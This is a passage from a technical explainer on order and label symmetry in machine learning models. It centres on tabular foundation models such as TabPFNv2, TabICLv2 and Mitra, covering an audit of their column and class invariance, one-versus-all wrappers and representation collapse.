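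An average can also combine parts of answers that don't belong together. Suppose a model has to name a city and its country. In one order it answers "Paris, France", and in the other "Rome, Italy", each with certainty. If we average the probabilities for city and country separately, then sample each one, we get "Paris, Italy" a quarter of the time, an answer the model never gives in either order. Averaging the probabilities of whole answers avoids this.

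Even after averaging over orderings, the probability a model gives to the start of a sequence can depend on how long the whole sequence is. Under the repeating-digits rule, the probability that the first two digits are "11" is 37.5% when averaging over the orderings of two digits, but 35.4% when averaging over the orderings of three.

A model can ignore order and still favour a label. If each option in Set-LLM kept its letter as part of its text, moving the options would have no effect, but the model could still prefer the option labelled A. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from the options of one benchmark because it implies an order. Removing letters does not by itself make a model ignore order. LLaVA gave the same answer in every order on 17% of 191 questions about images when it had to choose a letter, and on 61% without letters. Adding shared positions and the matching mask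 raised this to 95%.

| Symptom | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling interchangeable observations changes the prediction | Average over permitted orderings, or use shared positions with a matching mask | Shuffle again, and compare log loss before and after the repair |
| The answer stays in the same slot when the options move | Average log probabilities over all rotations | Repeat with the reversed list |
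| The answer follows a letter | Average over relabellings, or remove the letters | Exchange the letters while the options stay in place |
| Renaming symbols changes the solution | Parallel streams, or random embeddings if symmetry on average is enough | Rename the symbols, undo the renaming in the output and compare |
| Shuffled prompts give the same prediction, but reordered sequences have different probabilities | Average the probabilities of whole sequences | Measure the exchangeability gap together with the loss |
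| The model is overconfident in every order | Recalibrate it, since averaging won't help | Compare confidence with accuracy on new data |
| Accuracy falls after a change of positions or mask | Distil from the original model, and restore attention between items that need each other | Test accuracy and consistency on tasks not used in training |
| Averaging raises the loss | Stop averaging over orderings that carry information | Repeat with only the permitted orderings |

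## A full case: models pretrained for tables

A *tabular foundation model* is a transformer pretrained on many tables, mostly synthetic, that predicts the missing labels in a new table from its labelled rows. For example, a hospital might have a table with one row per patient, columns for age, blood pressure and blood tests, and a diagnosis for all but the newest patients. The model fills in the missing diagnoses. Its developers generate the training tables, so they know what prior they intended. Its users want the predictions to respect three symmetries.

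### How the models are trained and used

Later models pretrained for tables followed the approach of TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2023. *EquiTabPFN* (Arbel, Salinas and Hutter, 2025) describes how TabPFN was trained. As in the coin-tossing experiments, a program draws a hidden quantity, then draws every row independently given that quantity. Here the hidden quantity determines how the columns and the label are related. The network learns to predict the labels withheld from some of the rows, so the program that generates the tables defines the intended prior.

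The programs have become elaborate. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) generate each table from a random graph in which every node computes a random function of its parents, such as a decision tree or a smooth curve. They take the columns and the label from randomly chosen nodes. They trained the model on about 35 million such tables.

In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) mix tables from random graphs with tables whose labels come from decision trees and combinations of trees. To choose the mixture, they trained a separate model on each kind of table and tested it on the others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained only on graph tables scored 0.96 on tables from one kind of random forest but 0.75 on tables from "extra trees", a more randomized variant. The extra-trees tables therefore added something that the graph tables lacked.

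Each of these models takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together as input and predicts the missing labels by in-context learning, without any change to its weights.

| Model | Parameters | What the network treats as a token | Where column order enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 7.2 million | A row's values in two neighbouring columns | A position vector for each pair, and the pairing itself |
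| TabICLv2 | 27.6 million | A row's values in three columns, later the whole row | Rotary encodings, and the grouping into threes |
| Mitra | 75.7 million | One cell, plus one label slot per row | Nowhere |

### Which symmetries the task calls for

Row order shouldn't matter, because the rows are independent given the hidden quantity and therefore exchangeable. Column order shouldn't matter either, because none of the three models uses column names. Moving "age" from the fourth column to the ninth in every row changes nothing relevant. The class codes are arbitrary, so if "flu" changes from class 0 to class 2, its predicted probability should stay the same. Qu and colleagues shuffle the columns and the class codes of their synthetic tables, which makes the intended prior symmetric under both operations.

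Some real tables don't fit these assumptions. In a public dataset called hill-valley, the columns are 100 successive heights along a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve has a hill or a valley, so column order is informative. In a dataset of red wines, the classes are quality grades, which have a natural order. Training on shuffled columns and class codes doesn't reward a model for using either kind of order.

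### The audit

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Marin Biloš and three colleagues at Morgan Stanley tested the models on 49 classification datasets. The models ignore row order by construction but fail the test of relabelling the classes. Only Mitra also ignores column order by construction.

The broken symmetries usually have small effects. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 each kept 98.2% of their predicted labels when the columns were reordered. When the classes were relabelled, they kept 96.7% and 97.7% respectively.

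The effects are larger on some datasets. For each dataset, Biloš and colleagues compared the best and worst accuracy over 15 runs with shuffled columns. The gap for TabPFNv2 reached 8 percentage points on a dataset about printing faults, and its median across datasets was 2.7 points. The median for TabICLv2 was 1.5 points. The 15 runs combine three shuffles with five random seeds, and the seed also determines which rows the model has to predict, so part of the gap may not come from column order. In a separate check on six of the larger datasets, the gap across eight column orders averaged about 1.6 points for TabPFNv2 and 1 point for TabICLv2.

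### Edits that make column symmetry exact

TabPFNv2 gives each pair of columns a position vector, which it computes by multiplying a position code by a matrix W and adding a constant vector b. When W was set to zero, every pair got the same vector, b, and average accuracy stayed at 85.4%. Deleting b as well cut accuracy to 33.8%. Since b is the same for every pair, it contains no information about order, so the network evidently needs it for some other purpose.

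With W at zero, reordering whole pairs of columns doesn't change the network's output, but moving a column from one pair to another can. The paper's main text also claims invariance to swapping the two columns within a pair, but its synthetic tests support less than that. Predictions passed only six of nine tests with shuffles that kept the pairs together, and none of nine with arbitrary shuffles. TabPFNv2 processes the columns in order before they reach the network, which may explain some of the failures.

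For TabICLv2, the edit is to remove the rotary encodings. This makes the model invariant to circular shifts of the columns, but not to other shuffles, because it still combines each column j with columns j + 1 and j + 3, wrapping around from the last column to the first. With seven columns, the groups are 1-2-4, 2-3-5, 3-4-6, 4-5-7, 5-6-1, 6-7-2 and 7-1-3. Shifting every column by one place produces the same groups in a different order, which doesn't affect attention without position encodings. Swapping only columns 1 and 2 produces different groups.

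TabICLv1, the previous version, has no groups. Removing its rotary encodings makes it invariant to every column order, at a large cost in accuracy.

| Model | Edit | Column changes that leave predictions alone | Orders covered, out of 479,001,600 for 12 columns | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Set W to zero | Whole pairs trade places | 720 | 85.4%, 85.4% |
| TabICLv2 | Remove rotary encodings | Circular shifts | 12 | 86.4%, 86.2% |
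| TabICLv1 | Remove rotary encodings | Any | All | 85.1%, 69.7% |
| Mitra | None needed | Any | All | 86.0% |

The paper states that the edits eliminate all variability in the predictions, but for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 this can hold only for the few orders in the table. Users who want invariance to arbitrary column orders still have to average over shuffles, which TabICLv2 does by default, or choose a model like Mitra.

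### One-versus-all

The fix for class labels, *one-versus-all*, is simpler and works on all these models. It splits a problem with C classes into C two-class problems. For three diagnoses, the model runs once on "flu or not", once on "cold or not" and once on "allergy or not". If these runs give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, dividing by their sum gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each run codes its own class as 1 and the rest as 0, so relabelling the classes only changes the order of the runs.

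With this wrapper, relabelling the classes never changed a label predicted by TabPFNv2 or TabICLv2 on 21 datasets with more than two classes, and accuracy was no lower than before. Mitra's accuracy on 24 such datasets was 84.1% with and without the wrapper. The probabilities may still be poor, because nothing makes those from the separate runs add up to 1. The wrapper needs ten runs for ten classes, compared with 3,628,800 for averaging over every order of the class codes.

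The way TabPFNv2 makes predictions helps to explain why class codes matter so little to it. Biloš and colleagues found that its predictions are close to a weighted vote among the labelled rows:

P(class c) ≈ sum of aᵢ over the labelled rows i in class c

where aᵢ is the attention that the new row pays to row i in a late layer. Relabelling the classes relabels the votes in the same way. The asymmetry has to come from the weights aᵢ, which can depend on the learned vectors for the class codes, or from what the remaining layers do. The match is imperfect: the vote has a correlation of 0.89 with the model's probabilities and is 5 points less accurate.

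### Training an invariant model from scratch

Biloš and colleagues also trained four versions of TabICLv1 from scratch, each with or without rotary encodings and with one of two kinds of class output. One kind, the class-invariant output, gives each class its own column of 0s and 1s in the input and scores every class with the same weights. The table shows average accuracy in percent on a different collection of datasets.

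| | With rotary encodings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class output | 82.9 | 82.1 |
| Class-invariant output | 82.6 | 80.3 |

Training without rotary encodings reduced performance by 0.8 points, whereas removing them from the finished model reduced it by 15.4. The two figures come from different benchmarks, but the gap is so large that most of the 15.4-point drop probably came from damaging a network that had adapted to the encodings.

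Full invariance lowered performance by 2.6 points, more than twice the 1.1 points lost when the two changes were made separately. Each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of this extra loss is due to chance. Biloš and colleagues' explanation is that TabICLv1 lacks a component that an invariant model needs. *TabICL* (2025) describes how the model compresses each row into a single vector before adding the labels, so it has to summarize the columns without using the labels to determine which ones matter.

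### Representation collapse

A model with too much symmetry can give the same internal representation to rows that need different predictions, a failure called *representation collapse*. Suppose a table has three columns of 0s and 1s, and the label is the first column. If the model retains only the number of 1s in each row, the best it can do is predict the more common label for each count.

| Number of 1s | Rows | Correct labels | Best single answer | Rows right |
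|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

It gets at most 6 of the 8 rows right, however many labelled examples it has. The limit falls as columns are added. For an odd number of columns m, it is

1/2 + C(m − 1, (m − 1)/2) / 2ᵐ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is 75% for three columns, 69% for five and 62% for eleven, and it approaches 50%.

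The task requires invariance to swapping columns *in every row at once*. The model in this example is also invariant to swapping values in one row alone, such as changing 100 to 010. Because of this extra symmetry, the model cannot use the other rows to predict which columns contain the 1s, just as a prior unchanged by flipping a single patient's outcome could not learn about that outcome from the other patients.

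The balance-scale dataset shows the problem in real models. It lists all 625 combinations of left weight, left distance, right weight and right distance, each from 1 to 5. The label is the side to which the scale tips, or "balanced". The scale tips right for the row 1, 2, 3, 4 and left for 3, 4, 1, 2, although both rows contain the same numbers. The four columns also have identical distributions, so a model can't distinguish them by their values.

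A model that uses only the four numbers in a row, and not their order, can get at most 323 of the 625 rows right, or 51.7%. When Biloš and colleagues removed the rotary encodings from the finished TabICLv1, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 49.3%, close to that limit. In another set of runs, accuracy dropped by 44 points, also to near the limit.

### How Mitra tells columns apart

Mitra has no column encodings, yet it scores 96% on balance-scale. It can distinguish columns by how they relate to the labels. In the three-column example, if all eight rows have labels, the first column matches the label in eight rows and each of the others matches in four. If the first column moves to third place, it still matches in all eight. The model can therefore make different predictions for rows 100 and 010 while remaining invariant to column order.

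This is possible because Mitra keeps a separate token for every cell, which preserves the column each value came from, and gives each row a label slot that interacts with the cells starting in the first layer. In every layer, attention between rows compares a new row's cell with the labelled rows' cells in the same column, and attention within rows combines the columns with the label slot.

Biloš and colleagues think that early labels and uncompressed rows are the main reasons why Mitra avoids collapse. This is plausible, but their ablations don't isolate either feature. Accuracy on balance-scale fell to 46% without attention within rows and to 8% without attention between rows. The second result would follow under any explanation, because a new row then has no access to the labelled ones. (About 8% of the rows in the dataset are balanced, so the damaged model may simply have answered "balanced"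 every time.)

### TabICLv2 without its defences

TabICLv2 uses rotary encodings and groups of three columns to guard against collapse, and both methods depend on column order. Before compressing a labelled row, it also adds a vector for the label to every cell, which Qu and colleagues call target-aware embedding.

With only the rotary encodings removed, accuracy on balance-scale was still 99.0%. The groups can't explain this result by themselves. Shifting a row's four values by two places swaps the left and right sides, which reverses the label unless the scale balances. But the shifted row produces the same four groups, and without rotary encodings the model has no record of the groups' order. It must be telling the columns apart in some other way, most likely through the labels.

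Removing both defences reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.3% on balance-scale, and from 99.0% to 48.5% on a similar synthetic dataset with 12 columns. Always giving the most common label would score about 47% on the 12-column dataset, so the model had learned almost nothing there. Accuracy on balance-scale was still well above the 51.7% limit, which suggests that the label vectors still helped.

Biloš and colleagues removed the groups by setting two of the three inputs to a trained layer to zero. This may itself have disrupted the network, so it is unclear how much of the loss is true collapse. TabPFNv2 lost 7 points on balance-scale and about 12 on the 12-column dataset without its position vectors or the second column of each pair.

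### Class symmetry by construction

EquiTabPFN builds equivariance under class relabelling into the network, so it needs no wrapper. Arbel and colleagues show why this matters with nine points on a grid, each in its own class. When they numbered the classes in three different ways, the original TabPFN produced visibly different boundaries between the points. Averaging over all orders of the nine classes would remove the problem but take 362,880 runs.

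They measure the harm with an *equivariance gap*, which is the model's expected loss minus the loss of its average over all class orders. If the training data favour no class code, the gap can't be negative for a convex loss, for the same reason that permutation averaging can't raise expected loss. For squared error, it has a simple form:

gap = E‖f − f̄‖²

where f is the model's prediction and f̄ is its average over class orders, with the relabelling undone. So the best possible network is equivariant, provided the architecture can represent the averaged predictions. An ordinary network has to learn this symmetry from examples, which uses up some of its capacity.

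TabPFN has separate weights for each class, both for encoding labels and for predicting them, as a language model does for each token. EquiTabPFN instead gives each row one token for its features and one for every class. All the class tokens use the same learned vector, multiplied by 1 for the row's own class and 0 for the others. Attention runs across classes as well as rows, and the output stage has no class-specific weights. The network can therefore accept more classes than it was trained on.

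Unlike one-versus-all, EquiTabPFN compares all the classes with one another in a single run, but it needs ten tokens per row for nine classes, compared with one in TabPFN. It still multiplies the features by a matrix with separate weights for each column, so column order can affect its predictions.

### Later designs

More recent models give columns an identity that doesn't depend on their position. *Towards Universal Neural Inference* (2025) introduces ASPIRE, a model built from permutation-equivariant modules and designed to ignore the order of the features and the labelled examples. It also uses column descriptions, so it can distinguish a column of weights from a column of distances even if their values are identical.

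TabK instead estimates how many clusters a table contains. In *TabK*, Bakhtyari, Mazoure and colleagues (2026) prove that the model's output is invariant to the order of both rows and columns. The network summarizes each column by its quantiles and adds this summary to every cell in the column. On 50 real datasets, its estimates were off by 1.04 clusters on average, compared with 2.14 for the next best method.

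TabK's design allows an extreme form of collapse. According to the paper's equations, each cell's vector is a multiple of the cell's value plus terms that are the same for every row, and the network averages these vectors across the row. Rows with the same average value therefore get identical vectors. For example, the network can't distinguish the rows 100, 010 and 001, even if their columns have very different quantiles. This evidently does little harm when the task is to count clusters, but a model with this design couldn't predict a label equal to the first column.

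Training can also encourage column symmetry without guaranteeing it. In *TabXLLM*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) write each row as sentences such as "The age is 54" and train a language model on copies of each row with the sentences in different orders. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and compares the rewards within and across orders. The model averaged 84.4% on 50 classification datasets, compared with 84.1% for TabPFN. The model uses column names, so swapping the names "age" and "income" without moving the values would change its evidence.

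### What the audit leaves untested

Biloš and colleagues did not vary the synthetic training data, so they can't separate its effects from those of the architecture. Mitra's design guarantees that it is invariant to column order, but its accuracy without column encodings is harder to explain. Mitra was trained on different tables from TabICLv2 and has almost three times as many parameters, and either difference could help it identify columns by their relation to the labels.

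The audit's results suggest that the training data matter. Mitra's two released versions have the same architecture but were trained on different mixtures of tables. On the 12-column dataset, the older version scored 89.3% and the newer one 96.9%. The comparison uses only three random seeds, but the architecture can't account for the difference.

Qu and colleagues found a strong interaction between architecture and training data. When they trained the TabICLv2 architecture on the older TabICL tables, it did worse than TabICL. The TabICL architecture trained on the newer tables only matched the original TabICL. Of all the components they varied, the training tables had the largest effect. An edit that doesn't hurt performance in a model trained on one set of tables might therefore reduce it a lot in a model trained on another.

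The audit also recommends a design that combines early labels, an output with no weights tied to particular classes, and Mitra's treatment of columns. Nobody has yet trained a model with all three. The paper says at one point that Mitra already has all three, but Mitra has a fixed output for ten classes and fails the relabelling test.

Finally, the tests check only one prediction at a time. As with the sharpened coin-tossing rule, each prediction could stay the same however the labelled rows are ordered, while the joint probability that two new patients have flu still depends on whose diagnosis the model predicts first. Comparing the probabilities of whole sequences in different orders would show whether this happens.
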